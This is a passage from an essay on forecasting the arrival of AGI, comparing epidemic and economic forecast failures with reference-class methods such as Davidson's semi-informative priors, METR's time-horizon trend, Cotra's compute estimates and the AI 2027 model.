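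The US Covid-19 Forecast Hub provides a fairer test. From April 2020 it collected weekly forecasts from more than 90 research groups before the results were in. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality in the United States* (Cramer, Ray et al., 2022) scored 27 of the models on how well they predicted deaths up to October 2021. Two thirds did better than a baseline forecast that deaths would stay at their latest level. Accuracy varied a lot from model to model and month to month. Errors were three to five times as large at 20 weeks ahead as at one week ahead.

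The most consistently accurate forecasts came from combining the models. Averaging helps because one forecaster's error can offset another's. If one group predicts 800 deaths, another predicts 1,200 and the true number is 1,100, the groups are wrong by 300 and 100. Their average, 1,000, is wrong by 100, so it does as well as the better group, and nobody has to know which group is better. But averaging can't remove an error that all the forecasters share. The recession forecasts were averages too, and they failed because nearly all the economists expected growth.

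Forecasts of Covid cases were least reliable when cases were rising, which is when people most needed them. Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges of COVID-19 case forecasting in the US*, examined about 9.7 million forecasts for one to four weeks ahead. While the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves were growing, ranges meant to contain the actual number of cases 95% of the time contained it less than half the time. Deaths are easier to predict a few weeks ahead because most of the people who will die have already caught the disease.

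Poor data made longer forecasts harder. In spring 2020, King noted in *The Perils of Bogus Quantification* that nobody knew the fatality rate because nobody knew how many people had been infected. A hundred deaths would be 1% of 10,000 infections but only 0.1% of 100,000. Forecasters who know only the number of deaths can't tell these cases apart, although in the second the disease is much less deadly and has spread much further.

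Epidemic forecasters also had difficulty allowing for changes in behaviour. A model can try to account for people going out less when they see hospitals filling up, but it is harder to account for their reaction to the forecast itself. In March 2020 researchers at Imperial College London estimated that about 510,000 people in Great Britain would die if nobody did anything to stop the virus. They said such inaction was unlikely, and a week later the government ordered a lockdown. The much lower death toll doesn't show that the estimate was wrong, because the estimate assumed that people would do nothing.

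### King and the 23,000 deaths

In November 2025 the official inquiry into Britain's handling of Covid reported that starting the lockdown on or just after 16 March 2020, instead of on 23 March, would have saved about 23,000 lives in England. According to the modelling it relied on, this would have cut deaths up to 1 July by 48%.

King says the inquiry should never have made this statement. He accepts that models can describe the general shape of an epidemic, but thinks they can't produce such a precise figure without accurate information about things like the fatality rate. Some of the most important inputs describe how people behave, which follows no fixed law. For example, the prime minister had already asked people on 16 March to avoid unnecessary contact, so the number of lives a lockdown would have saved that week depends on how many people would have stayed at home anyway.

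This criticism of a single figure is fair, and a range would have been better. But the inquiry had to judge whether the delay mattered, which would have been hard without some idea of whether it led to hundreds of deaths or tens of thousands. The 23,000 figure is also a weaker claim than a forecast, because nobody will see what would have happened with an earlier lockdown. The same would be true of a claim that a safety law had prevented an AI catastrophe.

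King makes the same complaint about the British government's budget forecasts, which put borrowing for 2029–30 at £67.9 billion. He says such figures have almost no chance of being exactly right. Forecasters who give ranges would agree, so his examples are a stronger argument against false precision than against giving probabilities.

### The simple model of AIDS

The World Health Organization model of AIDS that did worse than May and Anderson's simple one used detailed population data for each country. May and Anderson set out their approach in *Nature* in 1987. They calculated the number of people whom each infected person goes on to infect early in an epidemic as

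$$R_0 = \beta c D, \qquad c = m + \frac{\sigma^2}{m}$$

Here β is the chance of passing the virus to a partner, *D* is how long a person stays infectious, *m* is the average number of new partners a year, and σ² is the variance in that number. The variance matters because people with many partners are more likely both to catch the virus and to pass it on.

Suppose everyone in one town has two new partners a year. The variance is zero, so *c* is 2. In another town, 90% of people have one new partner a year and 10% have eleven. The average is still two, but the variance is 9, so *c* is 6.5. An infected person in the second town therefore infects, on average, more than three times as many others. A model that used only the average number of partners would not capture this difference, however much other data it contained.

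In their Prospect article, Kay and King say that people should use models to organise their thinking, not to make forecasts. But they praise this model as a better guide to how far AIDS would spread, which is a success at forecasting. They also chose this one example knowing how things turned out, and other simple models have failed. An AI forecaster could look for a similarly important variable, but may not know which one mattered until afterwards.

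### Whether AI is better or worse placed

The same causes of failure affect AI forecasts, but how much they do depends largely on whether the forecast is about what AI will be able to do or how it will affect society.

| Cause of failure | Position of AI forecasts | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Shifting behaviour | Better for capabilities, the same for social effects | A test result doesn't depend on what the public does, but jobs and growth do |
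| Reaction to the forecast | Better for the next few months, the same after that | Companies need time to change their plans |
| Poor data | Better for test results, worse for AGI | Researchers can repeat a test, but they don't agree on what counts as AGI |
| Turning points | Worse | There are few past changes of pace to learn from |
| Overly narrow ranges | Worse | Forecasters of distant dates get no results to correct them |

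Behaviour matters less in forecasting AI capabilities than in forecasting recessions, because AI progress depends largely on a few companies and their investors, whereas a recession depends on the spending of millions of households. This makes AI progress easier to follow, but one company's decision can change its pace. Forecasts of AI's effect on economic growth lack this advantage because that effect depends on households as well as the companies.

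A forecast of AI can change the outcome, but usually more slowly than a forecast of an epidemic. People can stay at home the day after they hear a warning about a virus, whereas a company that decides to build a data centre may wait years for it. Over a longer period, the reaction to an AI forecast could be just as large.

AI researchers also have better data in some ways than epidemiologists had in early 2020. They can give a new model the same tasks as an old one and compare the results, while nobody could go back and count the people who had caught Covid in February. But outsiders can't always test a company's newest models. METR needed weeks inside Anthropic to measure how fast Anthropic's models were improving. And a precise test score doesn't help much in predicting when AGI will arrive if people disagree about how closely the test approximates AGI.

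Turning points may be the most serious problem. In the recession study, forecasters who expected growth a year ahead were right 89% of the time, because economies usually grow, but they missed the recessions, when accurate forecasts mattered most. A forecaster who assumes that AI will keep improving at its recent pace could also be right for years and then miss a sudden acceleration or a long stall. Lifland and colleagues brought their dates forward after METR measured a faster pace, much as economists cut their growth forecasts once a recession was under way.

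Economists' ranges were too narrow even though they could check their forecasts against outcomes every few months for decades. AGI forecasters have had no outcome to check against, so their ranges may well be worse. The worst of Del Negro's results suggests that economists needed ranges twice as wide. If the same were true of the Forecasting Research Institute's experts, whose median is 2050, the middle half of their range would run from 2028 to 2080 instead of from 2039 to 2065. Nobody knows whether that correction is right for AI, but it would make both very early and very late dates more likely. Distrusting the experts' confidence is therefore no reason to conclude that AGI is further away than they think.

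Recessions and epidemics recur, so forecasters can measure how wrong they tend to be and adjust their next forecast. An and colleagues could count 153 recessions, and Cramer and colleagues could compare forecasts with deaths every week in every state. People who forecast AI test scores can also measure their errors this way. The arrival of AGI has no earlier case to measure errors from, so anyone who wants to correct forecasts of it has to rely on the errors in forecasts of other subjects.

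## Whether any past events are comparable

Nobody has built AGI, but people have reached other goals that once looked hopeless. A forecaster can count how often such efforts succeeded and measure how long they took, but must first decide which goals are similar enough to AGI to include. Narayanan and Kapoor think no past event is similar enough to show how likely AI is to cause extinction. Some forecasters think a loose comparison is better than none, at least for the arrival of AGI, and one of them has worked out in detail what the comparisons imply.

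### One event in many classes

The couple who wanted to marry in June got a 30% chance of rain by counting every June day, and 20% by counting only those that followed a dry week. Philosophers call this dependence on which cases are counted the reference-class problem. Someone deciding whether to found a startup would face it too. In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, Sempere suggests several rates that could help her decide, such as how often startups succeed, how often new businesses of any kind do, and how her friends' startups and her own past projects have fared. His point is that forecasts are most useful when they inform a particular decision, but his list also illustrates the problem, because each count may give her a different rate. The broader classes have more cases, but those cases are less like hers.

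Even an event that has never happened can be compared with several classes of past events. In 2015, forecasters were wondering whether Greece would leave the eurozone, which no country had done before. Tetlock, whom Narayanan and Kapoor quote, suggested treating a Greek exit as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement, or a forced change of currency.

Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the reference class problem also affects people who think of probabilities as degrees of belief, even though they don't have to count anything. If their theory of probability tells them what to believe on given evidence, they still have to decide how to classify the event. If it lets them believe anything consistent, they avoid the problem, but then Hájek sees no clear reason why they should act on the result.

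Insurers can tolerate the reference class problem because they make many predictions, whereas a forecaster of AGI makes only one. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that statistical methods can reduce the problem across a large number of predictions but can't solve it for any one of them.

### The classes people have proposed

Perhaps the closest comparison is with other ambitious goals that researchers in a field have pursued together. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021), a report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, lists eleven that scientists and engineers achieved. They took a median of 75 years. AI research is usually said to have begun at Dartmouth College in 1956, so if AGI were typical of the list, it would arrive in about 2031. But the list includes only successes, so it can't be used to estimate how often such efforts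 fail, and Davidson could correct for this only by judgement.

His reviewers proposed less favourable comparisons for AGI, such as the very old ambitions of immortality, teleportation, turning lead into gold cheaply and flying to the moon. People have achieved only the last of these. Another suggestion was to measure the time from an idea to a working machine. That took about a century for the computer, from Charles Babbage to Alan Turing, but more than two thousand years for the aeroplane if the ancient Greeks count as the start.

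AGI would also change work everywhere, so one could ask how often technologies that do this appear. If steam power, electricity and the computer all qualify, they have come about once a century since 1700. Someone who thinks AGI would be a much bigger change might count only the farming and industrial revolutions, which makes two in roughly 12,000 years, or one every 6,000. Davidson also assumes two such events, but he gives more weight to years in which technology advanced quickly, as it does now. The weighting alone raises the current chance of another to about 1 in 130 a year.

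The economist Robin Hanson has treated farming, industry and AI as successive transitions of the same kind. One reader of an essay by Kokotajlo thought people overstated this comparison when they presented it as hard statistical evidence. There is only one gap between the two past transitions, which is a weak basis for predicting the length of the next.

AI Impacts has looked for sudden jumps in past technologies, such as the increase in explosive power with the first atomic bombs. If jumps are common, AGI could arrive with little warning. Counting them helps forecasters judge how abruptly AI might improve, but not when AGI will arrive. The count also depends on what is measured. Concorde, for example, was a jump in the speed of airliners but not in their passenger capacity.

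There is better data on mathematical conjectures. AI Impacts studied how long notable ones stay unsolved and found that an open conjecture has about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in the next year. Davidson uses this figure but considers conjectures the least informative of his four reference classes, because he doubts that proving one is much like building AGI.

Sceptics use a different reference class, earlier predictions that human-level AI was near. Every such prediction whose date has passed was wrong, on any definition that today's systems still don't meet. But a forecaster who always predicts "not yet" will look accurate until the year the event happens. Sempere imagines a catastrophe with a 2% chance of happening each year. Suppose it happens in the fiftieth year. After 49 years, a forecaster who always said 0% has a total Brier score of 0, and one who always said 2% has 0.02,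 which is slightly worse. A year later, their totals are 1 and 0.98, so the second forecaster is ahead.

Forecasters of catastrophe have even fewer past events to draw on. titotal points out that counting the deaths AI has caused so far would probably imply a very low chance of extinction, but the count would cover only the systems that exist now, while people who worry about extinction are worried about more capable ones.

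### Laplace's rule

A long run of failures still contains some information, and the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace found a way to estimate a probability from it. He asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, for someone who knows only that it has risen on each of the past *N* days. Simple counting gives 100%, even after three days. Laplace instead assumed that, before the first sunrise, every possible daily chance from 0 to 1 was equally likely. The chance of another sunrise is then (*N* + 1)/(*N* + 2), or 80% after three days. Simple counting gives the same result if one imaginary success and one imaginary failure are added to the record.

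Every year of attempts to build AGI has so far ended without success. After *n* such years, Laplace's rule gives a 1/(*n* + 2) chance of success in the next year. If we count 70 years from 1956, that chance is 1 in 72, and the chance of success within ten years is about 12%.

Davidson shows why this is too high. The same rule, applied in 1956, would have given a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and 91% within ten years, which is not credible for a hard research project. The rule's answer also depends on how one divides up the time. If each attempt lasts two years instead of one, the chance within the first decade drops to 83%, and if each lasts a month, it rises to 99%.

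### Davidson's method

The remedy is to replace Laplace's 50% with a more sensible chance of success in the first year, which Davidson takes from the past cases. Call it *f*. In the simplest version of his method, the chance of success next year, after *n* years of failure, is

$$\frac{1}{n + 1/f}$$

Laplace's rule is the special case in which *f* is 1/2. To get the chance over several years, one multiplies together the chances of failing in each year and subtracts the result from 1. Most of the terms cancel, which leaves a chance of success within *m* years of

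$$\frac{m}{n + m + 1/f - 1}$$

With *n* = 70 and *m* = 10, the results are as follows.

| Chance in the first year (*f*) | Chance next year, after 70 failures | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1/1,000 | 0.09% | 0.9% |
| 1/300 | 0.27% | 2.6% |
| 1/100 | 0.59% | 5.6% |
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1.4% | 12% |

Under Laplace's rule, seventy years of failure to build AGI have cut the chance of it arriving in a given year from 50% to 1.4%, but they barely lower a starting estimate of 1 in 300. That estimate implies even odds of AGI arriving within the first 299 years, so 70 years without it are not very surprising. Davidson concludes that the failure so far is a poor reason to think AGI is very unlikely in the next decade or two. Someone who puts the chance over that period at 1% must have other reasons, such as believing from the start that AGI would take many centuries.

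He chose *f* by asking what each class of past cases implied. The classes were research goals, transformative technologies and conjectures. He also checked whether he was being too optimistic. He estimated that research fields were trying to build about ten transformative technologies in 2020, and he expected fewer than 0.5 of them, on average, to arrive within a decade, so he couldn't give each one a high chance.

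| Class | Implied chance in the first year | Chance of AGI within ten years, after 70 failures |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious goals of research fields | 1/3,000 to 1/50 | 0.3% to 7.8% |
| Technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100 | Below 5.6% |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Below 4.8% |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | About 4% |

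Davidson settled on a range for *f* from 1/1,000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his best guess. He calls all of these arguments fairly weak and says a reasonable person could differ from his figures by a factor of three or more. The ten-year chances in the table are closer together than one might expect from such different classes, partly because he picked classes from which he could draw a meaningful figure. A list that included immortality and teleportation would have produced lower chances.

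The starting date matters less if ancient years count for less than modern ones, since inventors achieved far less in a typical ancient year. People have arguably been trying to automate their work since at least 5000 BC, and counting every year since then equally as a failure lowers the chance of AGI by 2036 to about 0.2%. When Davidson weights the years by population, economic growth or technological progress, the seven thousand years before 1956 count as only 139 to 220 modern ones. With *f* at 1/300, the chance of AGI by 2036, seen from 2020, is then about 3%, compared with 4% if the count begins in 1956.

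### Counting work instead of years

Kay and King would object that a year of AI research in 1960 was nothing like a year of it now, so the yearly odds of success can't have stayed the same. Davidson partly answers this by counting research done instead of years passed.

The number of researchers in the United States, across all fields, grew by about 4.3% a year from 1930 to 2014, and he treats a year of growth at that rate as an ordinary year. AI research has grown by about 11% a year, judging by the number of papers, so each calendar year of it counts as roughly two and a half ordinary ones. The 70 years since 1956 therefore count as about 174 ordinary years, and the next ten as about 25. Putting these numbers into the formula, with *f* still at 1/300, raises the chance within ten years from 2.6% to 5%, because the additional new attempts raise it by more than the additional past failures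 lower it.

Davidson also tries counting the computing power used to train the largest AI system. He assumes that five doublings of computing power count as one doubling of all the research done so far, a rate he bases on progress in a single image-recognition test. The years from 1956 to 2020 then count as about 190 ordinary years. The sixteen years from 2020 to 2036 count as about 37 if the most expensive training run by then costs $100 million, and about 69 if it costs $100 billion. The chance of AGI by 2036 is about 7% with the $100 million run and 12% with the $100 billion run.

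The cheaper run was a very cautious assumption. The largest training run in 2020 cost about $4.6 million, and spending on the largest runs had grown more than tenfold every two years between 2012 and 2018. At that rate, the largest run would have cost more than $100 million by 2023.

His central figure for computing power, 15%, is higher than either result because he also considers starting the count when computers became powerful enough to do what a brain does. That much later start removes most of the failures from the record.

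Davidson combined the three ways of counting, allowed about a 10% chance that AGI is impossible, and put the probability of AGI by 2036 at 8%. He got 1% with cautious choices throughout and 18% with bold ones. For 2100, his central figure was 20%, with 5% for the cautious choices and 35% for the bold ones. He set the weights by intuition and expected other people using the method to get different answers. He also calculated that if 2025 passed without AGI, the probability for 2036 would fall from 8% to 4.6%.

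Constant odds of success are more plausible per unit of work than per year, but nobody can check whether the odds are constant, because that would take several successes and so far there have been none.

### Whether the failures are really failures

Some researchers argued in *Nature* in February 2026 that existing systems count as AGI. If they are right, the run of failures has ended and the formula no longer applies. Davidson defines AGI as a system that can perform virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more than a human would cost. A forecaster who insists on that definition can keep counting failures. But Davidson admits that his method is too blunt to register small changes in the definition, because the judgements behind *f* are too vague. Someone who made the definition slightly harder to meet would probably choose the same *f* and get the same date.

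The method also treats every failure to build AGI alike. A program that could barely play draughts and a system that writes most of a company's software both count as "not AGI". Davidson left out such differences on purpose. He asked what someone should believe if they had been isolated since 1956 and had learned each year only how much research people had done and that AGI had not arrived. His answer is a starting point, which forecasters should adjust using whatever else they know.

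Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) explains the method with diagrams. When its author posted it on the forum LessWrong, a reader commented that the method was "useless", because research has no clear first attempt to which anyone could assign a probability. This is right about research, but *f* needn't describe a real event. Setting *f* at 1/300 means giving AGI even odds of taking more than three centuries, and a person can hold that view without thinking that research divides into attempts. However, the figure of three centuries still comes from the same four weak comparisons.

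A more realistic model, in which AGI needs several separate breakthroughs, changes the result less than one might expect. Suppose the chance of AGI within the first hundred years stays at 25%. Seen from 2020, the chance of AGI by 2036 is then 4.2% if it needs one breakthrough, 5.4% if it needs two independent ones, and 6.9% if it needs a hundred. Needing more breakthroughs makes early success less likely, so more of the 25% falls in later decades. These figures apply only to someone who doesn't know how many breakthroughs remain. Knowing that several remain could lower the chance.

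### The quarrel over the "outside view"

Forecasters often call this kind of reasoning the *outside view*, which means judging a project by how similar projects turned out and ignoring its particular plans. The *inside view* starts from those details. Kokotajlo (2021) argues in *Taboo “Outside View”* that AI forecasters should stop using both terms.

Kokotajlo argues that the outside view, which bases predictions on the statistics of past cases, has less to offer when there are fewer cases. If people had seen many AGI takeoffs, they could use those statistics to predict the next one. He is responding to a remark that any attempt to understand AGI takeoff has to use the outside view because no one has ever seen one, which he calls "exactly backwards".

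He also complains that people use "outside view" too broadly, to mean extending a trend, deferring to a survey, averaging several methods, or dismissing an idea because it sounds like science fiction. One well-known model of AI timelines appears on both his list of outside views and his list of inside views. He guesses that only about a fifth of the people who appeal to the outside view have a reference class in mind. The others rely on the good reputation that reference classes earned in forecasting tournaments, where forecasters had many similar cases. He does not object to reference classes themselves, and cites Davidson's four as a proper use of the term.

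Some of Kokotajlo's readers disagreed. One said that remembering to take the outside view had often made his beliefs more accurate, and that people misuse plenty of words worth keeping. Another still found it useful to distinguish arguments based on patterns from arguments about mechanisms. Kokotajlo replied that the milder advice to say exactly what one means was also sensible, but he stood by the stronger version.

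Even poor past cases can help a forecaster, because if she reasons only from how AI works, she has nothing outside her own argument to check it against. Sempere notes that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which had thought about advanced AI in great detail, failed to foresee the rise of large language models, as did nearly everyone else. He suspects that AI's future isn't among the possibilities people are now considering. He still wouldn't replace probabilities with scenarios, because scenario writers may assume even more about how events will unfold.

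Kokotajlo is right that the lack of precedents weakens a base rate. It also weakens detailed arguments about AGI, since nobody has been able to test them on an earlier case. A forecaster therefore has reason to use both, with limited confidence in each.

### What could settle it, and what a base rate is good for

Davidson suggests testing his method on the past by collecting the things that people in 1920 expected to be important in the twentieth century and seeing how well the method would have predicted them. The list would have to come from documents of the time and include hopes that were not realized. If about a tenth of the goals that the method gave a 10% chance were achieved, forecasters would have good reason to trust it in general, though they still wouldn't know whether AGI was a typical goal.

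Until someone does this, the past cases support only a wide range. Davidson's 1% to 18% is too broad for a government to use in deciding how much to spend. But it is reason enough to doubt a starting estimate of one in a million, or of 90%, made before looking at any evidence about AI itself.

A base rate also shows how strong the other evidence must be to justify a forecast. To raise the 4.6% chance of AGI by 2036 to 50%, a forecaster needs evidence that is about 21 times as likely to appear if AGI is coming by then as if it isn't. Reaching the same probability over a shorter period takes stronger evidence, because the base rate is lower. With *f* at 1/300, the chance within two years is about 0.5%. Lifland and colleagues give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. To raise 0.5% to the middle of that range, they need evidence that is about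 180 times as likely to appear if such AI is coming by then as if it isn't.

Strong evidence can outweigh a low base rate. The average chance that a pregnant woman will give birth on a given day is below 1%, but a midwife who sees strong, regular contractions rightly ignores that figure. She knows what contractions mean because she and others have seen many births. Forecasters who think AI's recent progress is a similar sign have no earlier arrivals of AGI to compare it with, so they need some other reason to believe that such progress leads to AGI.

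## Whether measured trends can stand in for past events

Forecasters have no earlier arrivals of AGI to count, but they can measure how quickly AI is improving and extrapolate the trend. They don't need a reference class for this, because the systems of 2020 and 2026 are points on the same trend. The extrapolation gives a date for AGI only if the trend continues and some point on it amounts to AGI.

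Most recent forecasts use METR's *time horizon*, the length of task that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They assembled 170 tasks, nearly all in software and machine learning, and for most of them they timed professionals who had about five years' experience on average. Picking out a certain type of file from four names takes a person three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input to a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and making a program that tests trading strategies run much faster takes eight hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours.

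Each AI system then tries each task about eight times, and software marks every attempt as a success or a failure. The researchers fit a curve to the results:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\ln h - \ln t)}}$$

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time people need for the task, and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is *h*, since *p* is one half when *t* equals *h*. If *h* is one hour and β is 0.86, the system has an 80% chance of success on a 12-minute task, 50% on a one-hour task and 20% on a five-hour task. The 80% horizon is then five times shorter than the 50% horizon, which is fairly typical, as Kwa and colleagues found that it was four to six times shorter.

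An AI with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours, and it usually finishes several times faster than a person. Its success rate can vary widely between tasks of the same length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

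The time a task takes also depends on who does it. METR's professionals were new to the code they worked on, as a freelancer or new employee would be. Kwa and colleagues gave contractors some of METR's own programming jobs, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. At that ratio, a 16-hour task would take a maintainer about one to three hours.

### Choosing a window

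The longest horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025. Kwa and colleagues found that it had doubled every 207 days on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. In January 2026, METR enlarged the set to 228 tasks, corrected or dropped some old ones, and remeasured 14 of the AI models (METR, 2026).

| Models released | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
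|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The figures in the first row match partly because METR kept the old measurements for pre-2023 models. In the other rows, the change in tasks alone made progress look about a fifth faster. Estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%.

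The choice of time window matters more than the choice of tasks. A long window contains more models, but the older ones are misleading if the pace of progress has changed. A short window avoids this problem but leaves very few data points. Kwa and colleagues had only seven leading models from 2024 and 2025, so they put little trust in the faster trend for those years.

In May 2026 METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Suppose a forecaster wants to know when AI will manage half of the tasks that take a person a working year, or 2,000 hours. That is 125 times 16 hours, which takes about seven doublings:

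$$\text{waiting time} = \log_2\!\left(\frac{2000}{16}\right) \times \text{doubling time}$$

| Horizon in May 2026 | At 89 days per doubling | At 207 days per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 8.5 hours | 23 months | 54 months |
| 16 hours | 20 months | 47 months |
| 55 hours | 15 months | 35 months |

Starting from 16 hours, the fast rate gives January 2028 and the slow rate gives April 2030. The sixfold uncertainty about where AI stands today shifts the fast forecast by eight months, while switching between the two rates shifts the date by more than two years. Requiring the AI to succeed 80% of the time takes two or three more doublings, which adds about 7 months at the fast rate and 16 at the slow one.

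Kwa and colleagues did a similar calculation for tasks that take one working month, and got a central date of mid-2029 with an 80% interval only about two years wide. They warned that this interval left out the main sources of doubt, since the trend may change and real work may differ from the tasks. Economists' ranges were too narrow even without such omissions. Simple extrapolation beat the experts in Tetlock's early study, but METR's trend has to hold over seven more doublings to reach tasks that take a working year.

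### Where the measurements run out

METR can measure an AI model only if METR has tasks that the model fails. By 2026 it was running short of such tasks, and it now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. It had also timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the times for the rest.

In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), the journalist Timothy B. Lee noted that METR's published figure of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had an interval from 5 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." In June, METR got three incompatible values for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and did not consider them robust.

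The doubling time is more reliable than any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the figures to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on the tasks. A large systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28–47%. But the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount doesn't affect how quickly the horizons double.

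ErnestScribbler could not test for an error that grows with task length. For example, if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best programmers, its recorded times for long tasks would be shorter than a typical professional would need, and recent AI would have improved faster than the chart shows.

The time a task takes people may also be an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as those that take 30, and that beyond 30 minutes difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

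Part of the fast trend since 2024 may come from models crossing this easy stretch. GPT-4o, released in 2024, had a horizon of about five minutes. A rough check is to measure growth only after the stretch. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 60 minutes in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.5 had one of 320 minutes that November, so the horizon doubled about every 113 days. Two noisy measurements can't settle the rate, but 113 days is much closer to 89 than to 207.

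METR has since built harder tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports on public models' ability to do AI research, and its title also describes these abilities as "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new tests include much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities are still growing exponentially, but the models do worse on tasks that need judgement than on coding.

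### Dates derived from a theory

Ajeya Cotra wrote her *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020) at Open Philanthropy, before anyone had measured time horizons. She estimated how much computing it would take to train an AI to do what a human brain does, and then when someone could afford it.

Ajeya Cotra assumed that a brain performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, though the true figure could be many times higher or lower. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so a brain performs about 10²⁴ operations while growing up. If training an AI instead required as much computing as all the nervous systems in evolutionary history performed, it would take about 10⁴¹ operations. Her other estimates fell between these, and most depended on how much data a network of that size would need. She then projected the price of chips, improvements in algorithms and companies' willingness to spend. Her median estimate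 for the arrival of transformative AI was around 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to 2040.

Cotra's lowest and highest estimates, 10²⁴ and 10⁴¹, are about 56 doublings apart. If the computing that a company could afford doubled every year, the highest would become affordable about 56 years after the lowest. Her forecast date therefore depended heavily on how she weighted the estimates, which was a matter of judgement. Her method also assumes that AI mainly lacks computing power. If it lacks an idea, the method can be used to estimate when AGI will become affordable, but not when anyone will know how to build it.

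The AI Futures Project starts from METR's trend instead. In the version it published with *AI 2027* in 2025, it gave substantial weight to the possibility that each doubling of the time horizon would take 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes four months, the time needed for *n* doublings is

$$4 \times \frac{1 - 0.9^{\,n}}{0.1} \text{ months}$$

Seven doublings then take 21 months instead of 28. But the total never exceeds 40 months, however many doublings there are, so the time horizon becomes infinite within three and a half years.

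titotal attacked this curve in 2025. It leads to infinity on nearly the same date however capable AI is at the start. Suppose the starting horizon were a thousand times shorter, which means ten more doublings. At a constant four months each, they would add 40 months to the forecast, but on the accelerating curve they add only 12. titotal also objected that the curve matched past horizons poorly and that the forecasters had given little evidence for it.

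Lifland, replying for the authors, accepted some of the criticisms and changed the model, but still defended an accelerating curve. An AI that could do any task a person can, however long, would have an infinite horizon, and steady doubling never reaches infinity. Kwa and colleagues agree that AGI could have an infinite horizon. This is a good reason to expect the curve to steepen at some point, but it doesn't show that the steepening has begun or that 10% is the right amount.

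Past data doesn't settle the matter either. METR fitted a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date to the horizons from 2019 to March 2025, but steady doubling fitted much better. It also considered a curve that levels off, but because growth has not yet slowed, tiny changes in the data would greatly change that curve's ceiling.

Later measurements were closer to the accelerating curve. When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, a commenter in *tdko's Shortform* (2025), a thread by tdo, noted that its 80% horizon was 25 minutes, while the *AI 2027* curve reached four hours by the end of the year, and doubted that any model would get there in time. But Naam gives Claude Mythos Preview an 80% horizon of four hours in early 2026, so the curve was off by only a few months. The *AI 2027* project has since replaced the curve with a model that simulates how computing power, researchers and AI together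 speed up research.

### Whether the pace will hold

METR's trend is not a good substitute for past cases because AI progress is not a stationary process. There are reasons to expect a slowdown and reasons to expect further acceleration.

Limits on money, chips and electricity could slow the trend. If spending on the largest training runs had kept growing since 2020 at the rate Davidson reported, a single run would cost $460 billion in 2030 and $4.6 trillion, more than Britain produces in a year, in 2032. Chip factories and power stations also take years to build. Spending must therefore grow more slowly at some point, and Kwa and colleagues expect better algorithms to make up for only part of the slowdown.

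AI-assisted research could speed up progress. METR, investigating Anthropic, compared the company's models on an index that combines many test scores. The Indian Express reports that the scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Allowing for other uncertainties, METR put the true speed-up between 1.3 and 3. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. According to Luisa Rodriguez in the podcast episode *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI building better AI), METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up.

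Outsiders can't check the 80%, because Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind it. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and saw a single large jump with the Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one. A one-time jump is no reason to forecast faster growth every year. Calling progress "twice as fast" also assumes that a point on the index represents the same amount of progress at every level.

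METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) provides more direct evidence from a small experiment. METR randomly gave participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and asked them to make a training program run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of work to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. This was a pilot with one task, and a program's speed is unusually easy to check. Making one researcher faster also does not speed up a whole company by the same amount. Anthropic employees told METR that Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, while the company's overall pace only doubled.

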